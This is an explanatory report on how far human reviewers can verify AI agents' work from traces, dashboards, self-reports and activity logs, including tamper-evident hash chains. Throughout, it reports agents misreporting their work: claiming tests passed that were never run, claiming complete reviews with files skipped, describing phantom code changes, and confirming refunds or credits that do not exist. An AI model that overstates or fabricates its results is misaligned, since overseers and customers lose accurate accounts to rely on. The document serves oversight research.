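# What a human reviewer can verify from a summary of an AI agent's behavior

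## What a reviewer is asked to approve, and what the reviewer sees

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or sending payments. Organisations that use agents commonly have a person, the reviewer, approve or reject a single action, a finished piece of work, or the use of the agent itself. Reviewers rarely watch the agent work. They base their decisions on a behavioral summary, which is any condensed account of what the agent did, in prose, numbers, charts or selected examples.

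How much of a summary a reviewer can verify depends on where its contents came from, so this section begins with the records that a single task produces.

### The records that one task leaves

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can watch. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to an online shopping cart. The agent first wrote a plan, which the user could edit. It then navigated the ordering site and wrote a final answer when it finished.

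A task like this leaves a plan, a log and a self-report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, separate these records by who or what writes them. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, which is its account of what it did, usually in its last message. The surrounding software writes the log, adding an entry each time the agent calls a tool.

Self-reports include action claims, in which the agent says it did something ("I sent the refund"), and outcome claims, in which it says a result was reached ("all tests pass"). In the final messages of several thousand real coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 12,831 action claims, 6,561 outcome claims and 1,075 statements that the agent had not done something. Outcome claims can be harder to check. A single log entry may settle whether the agent ran the tests, but confirming that "the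 bug is gone" may require a new test.

Logs are also long. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a run of Magentic-One, a team of five agents, on a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw record was 7,230 words long. Few people would read that much to check an answer of two city names, so developers build shorter displays.

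Reviewers most often see a trace, a readable display of the agent's steps. In Magentic-UI, it consists of the planned steps, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots and the final answer. A trace may mix log entries with sentences the agent wrote, and the two can look alike on the screen. In the pizza task, one participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read on the screen that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

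Businesses that run an agent over thousands of conversations condense the record of its behavior further. Customer-service platforms still offer a trace of each session, and Salesforce's *Investigate Agent Sessions and Intents* describes one that marks each successful step with a green check. But managers mostly start from a dashboard. The one described in Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores* shows the share of sessions that ended without a transfer to a person or another agent, the share that customers abandoned, the error rate, and a quality score from 1 to 5 assigned by a language model. Such a set of rates and counts is a statistical profile, which describes an agent's behavior over many tasks but doesn't show individual actions.

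These design choices matter because users have little else to go on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that they often understand agents mainly through what they can see, and that they care whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

### Three decisions that share a name

"Approval" covers decisions that differ a good deal in what the reviewer sees and in how much follows from a yes.

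**Allowing one action.** The agent pauses before a step and prompts the user to allow or deny it. In most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the user approves or denies single commands or single calls to an outside service. Some designs bundle related actions, and the coding agent Devin presents a whole plan for one decision. The prompt often shows only the command, and even a short command can tell the user almost nothing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes any code in the script.

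The trouble can also lie several steps back. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use the case of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that describes only the sending contains no sign of the problem. In their experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on one of four screens:

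| What the screen showed | Median time per decision |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the full log, arranged around one statement of the combined effect, with links to the supporting events | 33.2 seconds |

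Even the longest of these times is short for reconstructing a workflow of up to twelve steps. People decide everyday matters faster still. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Those who had to rule on all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

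Many of these decisions no longer reach a person. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automatic mode the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In that mode, an automated check replaces most approval prompts. When it does, people exercise judgment either beforehand, when they decide what the agent may do, or after the work is done.

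Reviewers usually accept finished software work through a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. The reviewer sees the diff (a line-by-line display of what changed), a description that the agent may have written, and the results of automated tests. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 merged pull requests at a London fintech startup, most of which involved agents. The company's two reviewing engineers were asked whether they read and understood every changed line. They rated their agreement 3 and 4 out of 5, and one explained that review agents did the line-by-line reading. For an approved change, the platform records the accounts, the revision, the test result and the times, but not who made the decision or what that person read.

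It is hard to say how long acceptance takes because the easily collected figures include waiting time as well as reading time. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that agent-written performance fixes took a median of 1.2 hours to close when maintainers merged them and 24.3 hours when they rejected them. A maintainer who merged a change within an hour may have spent forty minutes reviewing it or none. A second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues timed twelve people directly as they judged whether an agent's finished answer to a question was correct. They averaged between six and a half and nearly nine minutes per answer, depending on the display, including time spent thinking aloud and filling in the response.

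**Permitting a deployment.** The reviewer decides whether an agent may operate with certain tools in a certain setting. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that reviewers should assess the deployment, not the product. They identify a deployment by its model and version, the software and policies around the model, its tools, credentials and operating environment, the person accountable for it, and the time at which all this was in force. An agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent with credentials for live systems.

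The reviewer is often a board or a risk committee that receives a document or a dashboard. Hsu and colleagues observe that these bodies depend on the deploying institution's own description of its agent. Their deliberation time is much less well documented than the seconds people spend at a prompt. Their approval lasts longer than approval at a prompt because it covers every task the agent performs until somebody withdraws or changes the permission.

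### Verifying a claim and finding it plausible

To verify a claim, a reviewer needs a record that the claimant did not write, a check that the claim could fail, and the time, skill and access to run that check. If any of these is missing, the reviewer is taking something on trust, which may be reasonable.

The pizza order met every condition. The agent had not written the cart record in the browser, the participant was sitting in front of it, and a glance at it could have shown that the text was wrong. The participant accepted the text anyway. The conditions are harder to meet for a deployment, partly because the claim now comes from a team or a vendor with an interest in the answer. Even when the agent could not alter a log, the committee may see its contents on a slide that the team prepared.

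Finding a claim plausible requires much less than verifying it. The account only has to be coherent and contain nothing that seems wrong. Participants in the study of finished answers who accepted a wrong answer typically said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sensible list of steps is some evidence that an agent understood its task, but it is weak evidence that each step worked, because an agent that failed at one of the steps could have produced the same list.

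Manji's engineers said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. In one case the automated tests had passed, but an engineer ran a test five times on his own machine and it failed three times. One of the engineers said that review added little when it consisted of reading the diff alone.

Each check also verifies only one claim. Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies. The agent's figures passed because they fell within the accepted tolerance. But when the researchers reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the mean. Checking only the numbers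 would have confirmed the result and left a false impression of the method.

People also tend to skip checks they could run. Automation bias means relying too heavily on a machine's output and discounting information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of error that result, both familiar from aviation and monitoring work: people overlook problems the system doesn't flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result. A participant using Magentic-UI to compare aquarium ticket prices noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

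### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds (the retailer and its figures are invented). The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. After a trial period, a manager has to decide whether the agent may keep issuing refunds without a person approving each one. The manager receives a dashboard with this line at the top: "3,000 refund requests, 98% resolved correctly, 0 policy violations".

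The manager can check the number of requests immediately with an ordinary login to the retailer's ticketing system. That system stored the messages as customers sent them, so the manager can compare its count for the same dates with the reported number. Even without any access, the manager can see that the line doesn't give dates, the agent's version or a definition of "correctly".

A reviewer cannot test the 98% without knowing how it is defined, and the definitions in real products are not always what a reader would guess. According to *Reporting metrics & attributes*, the documentation for the commercial support agent Fin, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without objecting or asking for a person, so the total includes customers who silently give up. The "success rate" on Salesforce's dashboard is the share of interactions that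 included actions and completed without errors, so a refund to the wrong customer could count as a success if the software raised no error.

The manager could verify more by judging a sample of cases again, but would need the definition, the verdict on each case and the payment provider's records. The payment records matter because an agent may tell a customer about a refund that does not exist. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of the agent's tools can issue one. An agent that fails the task confirms the credit anyway, and a reviewer who read only the conversation would see a satisfactory ending.

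Verifying "0 policy violations" requires still more access. The claim means that a person or program looked for violations and found none, so the manager needs to know how they looked. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes one method of checking. The reviewer lists the agent's actions, such as refunds, refusals and transfers to staff, and any promises it made, then compares them with the policy and with what the tools returned. For that, the manager needs the logs, the policy in force at the time, and someone who can read both. The count also depends on which rules the checker applied. In another task from the refund benchmark, the operator instructs the agent never to tell customers that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. An agent that obeys misleads the customer, but a checker would count this as a violation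 only if the rules applied prohibited misleading customers.

The retailer's records don't contain everything the manager would like to know. If the agent refused a refund on a lamp that the customer said had arrived broken, and nobody asked for a photograph, the logs can show that it refused, but not whether the lamp was broken. Customers who left without a word may have been content or may have given up. The retailer could phone some of them, but that would mean gathering new evidence, and their memories may have gaps by then. The manager is also deciding about future refunds, while the profile describes past ones. Even a perfect record of the trial would only be evidence about the agent as configured at the time, and Hsu and colleagues hold that a new model version, an added tool or wider credentials can narrow such a profile or void it.

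## What an agent's own report leaves out

An agent's closing message covers only a small part of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this by comparing the plan, the log and the self-report in 5,851 real coding sessions, in which agents made 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The developers work in public repositories and agreed to have their sessions logged, so the collection reflects early adopters. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

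### How the measures work

Sentences and tool calls can't be compared directly, so the researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types: reading, writing, executing (running commands or tests), fetching from a network, organising (managing task lists and helper agents), and other. They then calculated several scores for each session that had the necessary records.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to. Each claim can match at most one action.

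$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

Recoverability estimates how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the self-report alone. The researchers gave a language model only the self-report, asked it to list the types of action implied, and compared the list with the log. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect list and 0 for a list with nothing right. It counts how many actions of each type match, regardless of order.

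$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matching actions}}{\text{actions listed} + \text{actions in the log}}$$

Repair measures whether the self-report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. R, P and L are the sequences of action types in the self-report, the plan and the log. LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

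$$\text{repair} = \frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that the self-report is closer to the plan.

In an invented session, an agent plans to read a configuration file, edit a program and run the tests. It reads seven files and then edits three, but never runs the tests. It reports, "I read the configuration, updated the program and ran the tests." Two of the three claims each match one of the ten logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. From the report, a reader would list one read, one write and one execution, of which two are right, so recoverability is 4/13, or 0.31. All three action types appear in the plan in the reported order, but only two appear in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or 0.33.

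### How much of the omission is compression

Across 5,115 sessions, agents mentioned an average of about one action in eleven (mean omission was 0.906). Mean recoverability was 0.202. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, so a thin self-report was a weak warning sign.

Most of this gap exists because self-reports contain far fewer claims than sessions contain actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median self-report had four claims. Four claims can match at most four actions, so at least 55 of the 59 (93%) go unmentioned however careful the agent is. The small number of claims limits recoverability in a similar way. A reader who listed one action per claim and got all four right would score 8/63, or 0.13, which is close to the observed median of 0.14.

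So the scores mainly show that self-reports are short, and a useful report has to be short. If an agent opened forty files before it found the faulty one, few reviewers need the list. But the formula gives every action the same weight. In these logs, 1,148 actions matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. Leaving out one of those could matter more than leaving out forty file reads, but would barely change the score.

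A better test of harmful omission asks whether an agent discloses a gap that the reader needs to know about. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By that generous standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete reviews:

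- 19.6% of the agents disclosed the gap
- 27.5% left it unmentioned
- 52.8% claimed a complete review

The need to keep a summary short doesn't justify the omission, since one sentence would have been enough to disclose it. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for everyday work.

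### Drift toward the plan

Median repair was exactly zero in the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, so self-reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that repair rose with divergence, the share of the plan that the log does not contain in the planned order. Agents that followed their plans wrote self-reports that tracked the log, while those that departed furthest from their plans wrote self-reports that resembled the plan more than the actual work. The rank correlation between divergence and repair was 0.55, and the relationship held after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of all three sequences.

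Some of this relationship follows from the formulas. Repair can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the self-report shares with the plan also appears in the log.

The sorting into types may add to the effect, because the researchers classified planned steps and claims by their wording but classified logged actions by tool and command. For example, "update the branch" sounds like writing, but an agent may do it by running a command. The plan and the self-report would then agree with each other and disagree with the log, even though the agent did what it had planned. The finding is therefore only suggestive, but it gives reviewers a reason not to treat a self-report that closely matches the plan as evidence that the agent carried the plan out.

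### Claims with nothing behind them

The cases the researchers checked by hand are easier to interpret than the averages. One agent wrote "All tests pass" but never ran the tests. Its log showed twelve reading and executing actions, and every command it executed was a text search through the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but it had only displayed the changes and their status. A third reported creating a pull request, but it had only inspected an automated build and read some files.

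The session log supported other claims. For example, an agent that said it had posted a review comment had run the one command that posts it. Some claims included numbers that nobody could check from the session, such as "added 62 new tests" when the log showed only a few writes and a commit.

One log entry was enough to confirm the review comment, but confirming an outcome claim such as "All tests pass" takes several steps. The reviewer has to find the command that ran the tests, read its result, make sure the agent ran it after its last edit, and know what the tests cover. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, add that reviewers need to know whether a check belonged to the project or was a script the agent wrote for itself. An agent's pull request description is a poor source for these answers because the agent is describing its own work.

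An agent's code can still be wrong when the agent truthfully reports that its test passed. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which a coding agent's own test had passed, and compared them with hidden tests. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the test file or module that the hidden tests belonged to. In those runs, 28% of the code changes still failed the hidden tests.

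In many false claims about outcomes, the agent did something real but claimed a wider result. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of them. In one case, a rebuilt plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for the program that the plugin had to work with. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was live and the service healthy, but the health check it had run was of the previous version.

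Still, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps that *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) could check. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that would make the work look finished. In twelve runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

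### Why the study gives no overall rate of false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. To check the model's verdicts, they had a sample of 99 of those claims coded by hand, with the verdicts hidden.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
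| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, and the human coder labeled 36% as supported. They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. At those rates, they would agree on about 45% of claims by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or 0.185, which is too low to rely much on the model's verdicts.

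The matching rules and the judge together marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. The researchers draw no conclusion from this figure, which they regard as a lower bound because the judge was lenient. They cannot use the 99 claims to correct it, because they picked those claims from each of the judge's verdict categories rather than at random from all claims.

The human verdicts were also less clear-cut than the table suggests. In an earlier round that allowed "partial" as an answer, 77% of the judgments were "partial". An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, a developer might have run the tests in another window, where the session log would not record them.

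The failed check is a reason for caution about using a model to screen self-reports. The judge approved 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected, which are the claims a screen should catch. It was also a Claude model, from the same family as most of the agents it assessed. Research on other tasks has found that models can favor their own output, but the study did not test for this.

Other model checkers do better. Yang and colleagues built one on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave it a list of typical reporting errors to look for. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, meaning false or unsupported, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-line request, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The checking procedure evidently matters a good deal, although the researchers caution that their annotations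 may share errors with the checker. A team that relies on such a checker needs its own sample of hand-labelled claims, and should look separately at the unfaithful claims the checker misses, because a single agreement figure can hide them.

### Other counts of inaccurate reports

Yang and colleagues also annotated 435 self-reports from SWE-chat by hand and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37.2%. They present this figure as a description of their sample, not as a rate for the whole collection. Its closeness to the 35.3% above is a coincidence, because that figure counts single claims rather than self-reports.

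Developers notice some of the inaccurate claims agents make about their own work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes they kept. In one, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent said all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got a database error because a column it needed did not exist.

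The 22.6% is a share of noticed problems, so it doesn't measure how often self-reports are wrong. False claims that nobody questioned aren't counted. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of noticed problems that involved inaccurate self-reports rose, but this doesn't show that false reports became more common, because the rate of all noticed problems per user message fell. This study also isn't independent of the two above, since 5,785 of its sessions come from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues drew their challenged claims from SWE-chat's annotations.

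Pull-request descriptions provide a separate body of evidence. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents on how well the description fitted the code. The score combined three signals:

- whether the length of the description suited the amount of changed code
- whether the kinds of file it mentioned had in fact changed
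- whether its language matched the type of task

406 pull requests, or 1.7%, counted as highly inconsistent. The researchers classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was a "phantom change", where the agent describes a change that is not in the code. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the work, and 18.8% were placeholders or incomplete.

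The rate is low partly because the score misses some misaligned descriptions. If an agent edits the right file but wrongly writes that the edit fixes the bug, the description would probably pass, because the length, file type and task would all fit. When the researchers compared the score with their own reading of 600 pull requests, they found that it flagged 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and that 74% of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned.

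Maintainers merged 115 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests (28.3%), compared with 80.0% of the others. This gap may come partly from unfinished drafts that maintainers would have rejected anyway, rather than from reviewers catching false descriptions. More than half of the inconsistent group came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers merged only 3.4% of those. The researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these pull requests were probably drafts.

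When agents' self-reports are wrong, they tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer can give more credit to an admission of unfinished work than to a claim of completion.

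### Omission, error and deception

Suppose the refund agent calls the payment tool and the tool returns an error message. If the agent tells staff only that it has answered the customer, it has omitted the failure. If it misreads the message as a confirmation and reports that it issued the refund, it has made a mistake. If it recognizes the failure and still reports that it issued the refund, it has deceived staff.

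An honest error and a deliberate deception leave the same log entry and the same false sentence. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the time, in a setting that requires faithful reporting. If testers have only a log that shows a failed test and a message that says all tests passed, they can call the message wrong, but the verdict on honesty remains "inconclusive". The best evidence would be the reasoning text that the model produced just before it reported, though even that may be incomplete. The definition excludes omissions, although leaving something out can mislead a reader just as badly.

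The difference matters mainly to developers trying to fix the agent. If the software around the model dropped the error message before the model wrote its report, they can repair that software. If the model had the message and contradicted it, they need to look at the model. The distinction matters little to a reviewer deciding on one refund, since the customer has not received the money in either case.

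The coding sessions rarely contain enough evidence to tell these apart. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning text in only 11.5% of sessions, with a median length of 40 characters, which suggests the logs held summaries of the reasoning. They note that in the unsupported cases the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the conversation in 48% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reports.

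Training could produce the lean toward success even if the agent has no motive for it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who see only a final report may reward a convincing claim of completion and mark down an honest account of partial work. Another possibility is that models trained on easy tasks always did the work they reported, so they never learned to distinguish finishing a task from saying it was finished. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

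Developers, who can observe more of a model's behavior, have reported some cases of models knowingly saying false things. Anthropic states that its model Mythos 5.1 follows operators' instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do, though the company's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. These cases of following instructions don't explain why an agent would write "All tests pass" when nobody had asked it to mislead.

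## What an activity log can prove

The harness, which is the software surrounding an agent, usually writes the entire activity log. The log is better evidence than a self-report because the agent doesn't write it. But a reviewer who relies on the log is trusting the harness to have recorded everything and recorded it correctly.

### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose the retailer's refund agent pays back $40 on order 118. Different systems record the four stages.

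| Stage | What happens | Who writes the record | What can be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer asks for a refund | The ticketing system, and the harness copies the message into the log | Earlier messages, or the policy in force |
| Tool call | The model asks the refund tool to pay $40 on order 118 | The harness, using the model's output | Calls that the harness rejected |
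| Result | The payment provider replies "success" | The harness, using the provider's reply | Replies that never arrived |
| Outside change | $40 moves to the customer | The payment provider, in its own records | The agent's log has no direct record of this stage |

The tool call shows only that the agent issued the command, since the provider could have rejected it. The result shows that the provider accepted the command, but an accepted command may not have the intended effect, so a reviewer has to check the provider's records to learn whether it did.

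In one test run in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent acting for the user Alice sent a request that named a different user, "audit", as the person resolving the matter. The system refused the request, and its data did not change. A reviewer who counted every logged request as a completed change would have reported a violation that never happened.

When an agent receives no reply to an action, the log can't prove whether the action took effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice but receives no acknowledgment. The payment has gone through, but the harness sends it again and the company pays twice. The paper therefore separates what happened from what the harness observed, which can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". A reviewer can't identify the unknown cases in a log that records only success or failure.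 *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes following each action with a read-only check of the outside system. The result may still be "unknown", because some systems take time to show an update.

A success message can also be true but incomplete. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with approval to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and returns success, but a database rule also automatically creates a notification that nobody approved. The agent didn't request the notification, so its log contains no request for one. A reviewer who looked up the invoice afterwards would see the new status but not the notification.

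In other cases, the log records an extra change that a check of the outcome misses. In a task from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks an agent to answer a client's complaint by email. Four of eleven models sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to a linked support ticket. A check for the reply alone would pass all four.

### Gaps that nobody intended

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps in logs that nobody had tampered with. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps, some caused by badly formed calls, appeared in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, so the logs omitted requests but no changes to files. Across five harnesses, only 33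 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

The researchers could find the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness. Ordinary users have no such record. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote to the log.

A harness can also add text that looks like the agent's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. In 25 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The dataset's human annotators blamed an agent for all 25 failures, though in some of them an agent may also have made a mistake earlier.

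### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

Someone with access to a log could edit it afterwards, perhaps to hide a mistaken refund. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable, usually with a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

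Here e_i is the i-th entry and h_i is its hash. The idea is decades old, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Real hashes are long strings of characters, so this example uses a toy function. Starting from 0, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last two digits. The log holds refunds of $40, $85 and $60, and someone later changes the $85 to $25.

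| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Altered refund | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 40 | $40 | 40 |
| 2 | $85 | 7 × 40 + 85 = 365, so 65 | $25 | 7 × 40 + 25 = 305, so 05 |
| 3 | $60 | 7 × 65 + 60 = 515, so 15 | $60 | 7 × 5 + 60 = 95, so 95 |

If the editor changes only the amount, the stored hash, 65, no longer matches the entry, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. If the editor also recomputes that hash and all the later ones, the chain is consistent again but ends in 95 instead of 15. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash can detect this change.

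The toy function would be easy to fool, since a refund of $185 gives the same hash as one of $85. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do. The system uses the standard function SHA-256, which was designed to make such matches infeasible to find. The paper acknowledges that, as with the toy chain, an administrator who rewrites the whole table escapes detection unless the latest hash is also stored elsewhere. That outside copy protects only the entries made before it was stored. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log an operator runs for itself still requires trust in the operator.

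A hash chain whose latest hash is held elsewhere proves that nobody has altered the entries since that hash was stored, but not that they were true or complete when the harness wrote them. If the harness had never recorded the $85 refund, the other two entries would still have formed a valid chain.

Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then making aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but comparison with the record kept outside the harness revealed the falsification in every one. Designers of such systems sometimes acknowledge this limit. For example, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal.

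### When a log can show that something did not happen

Reviewers often want to be sure that an agent did not do something, as in the claim "no other account was touched". A single log entry can refute that claim, but supporting it takes much more evidence.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the difference with an invented firm. The firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. If the mail gateway shows even one such email from the agent that has no entry in a complete record of approvals, the claim is false, whatever other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every such email. In the example, the agent's validly signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route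 that its log didn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classifies the fourth email as "undecidable".

An auditor who reads only the agent's log cannot establish that the agent committed no violation, however careful the auditor is. If an agent commits no violation, its log will show none. But the log would look the same if the agent had also taken one forbidden action that the harness never recorded. An auditor applying any rule to the log alone would therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries would also be the same.

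The refund agent's manager therefore has to ask which routes the agent could use to reach a customer account. Besides the refund tool, these could include a general database tool, a command line on a machine that stores the database password, and an automatic rule inside the database. Zhang and colleagues require their system to either observe or block every route by which an action could make a lasting change, and the system stops the operation if it finds a route it can't classify. If the retailer meets that standard, and the records are complete for the dates in question, the absence of other account numbers supports the claim.

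A record of changes can't rule out that the agent read another customer's details, so a claim that the agent didn't touch them has to make clear whether touching includes reading.

Even then, a reviewer has to trust that someone listed the routes correctly. Zhao considers it infeasible to prove that every action went through at least one recorded path, but engineers can make a bypass harder and test for one. In one set of 84 runs, Dai and colleagues confined the agent to a network whose only exit passed through their recorder, and no outside connection succeeded by any other route.

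### What a log tells a code reviewer

Code reviewers need to know more than which actions an agent took. Estes and colleagues listed eleven kinds of information reviewers need, seven from an earlier study of review discussions and four that matter especially for agent-written code. They then judged how fully an agent's log, including any reasoning text in it, could supply each one.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Answered by the log? | What the log contains |
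|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Directly | The agent, the model and the task prompt |
| Verification | Partly | Checks run after the last edit, their results and who wrote them |
| Whether the description matches the code | Partly | Events to compare with the agent's claims |
| What the change does | Partly | The agent's stated reasoning |
| Why the agent made it | Partly | The agent's stated reasoning |
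| Surrounding code | Partly | Files it read but didn't change, and search results it never opened |
| Whether the change is necessary | Partly | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit |
| Alternatives | Partly | Edits that it tried and dropped |
| Impact and completeness | Partly | Whether it looked for other code that uses what it changed |
| Whether to split the change | Partly | Edits grouped by the goal they served |
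| Specialized expertise | Not at all | Nothing |

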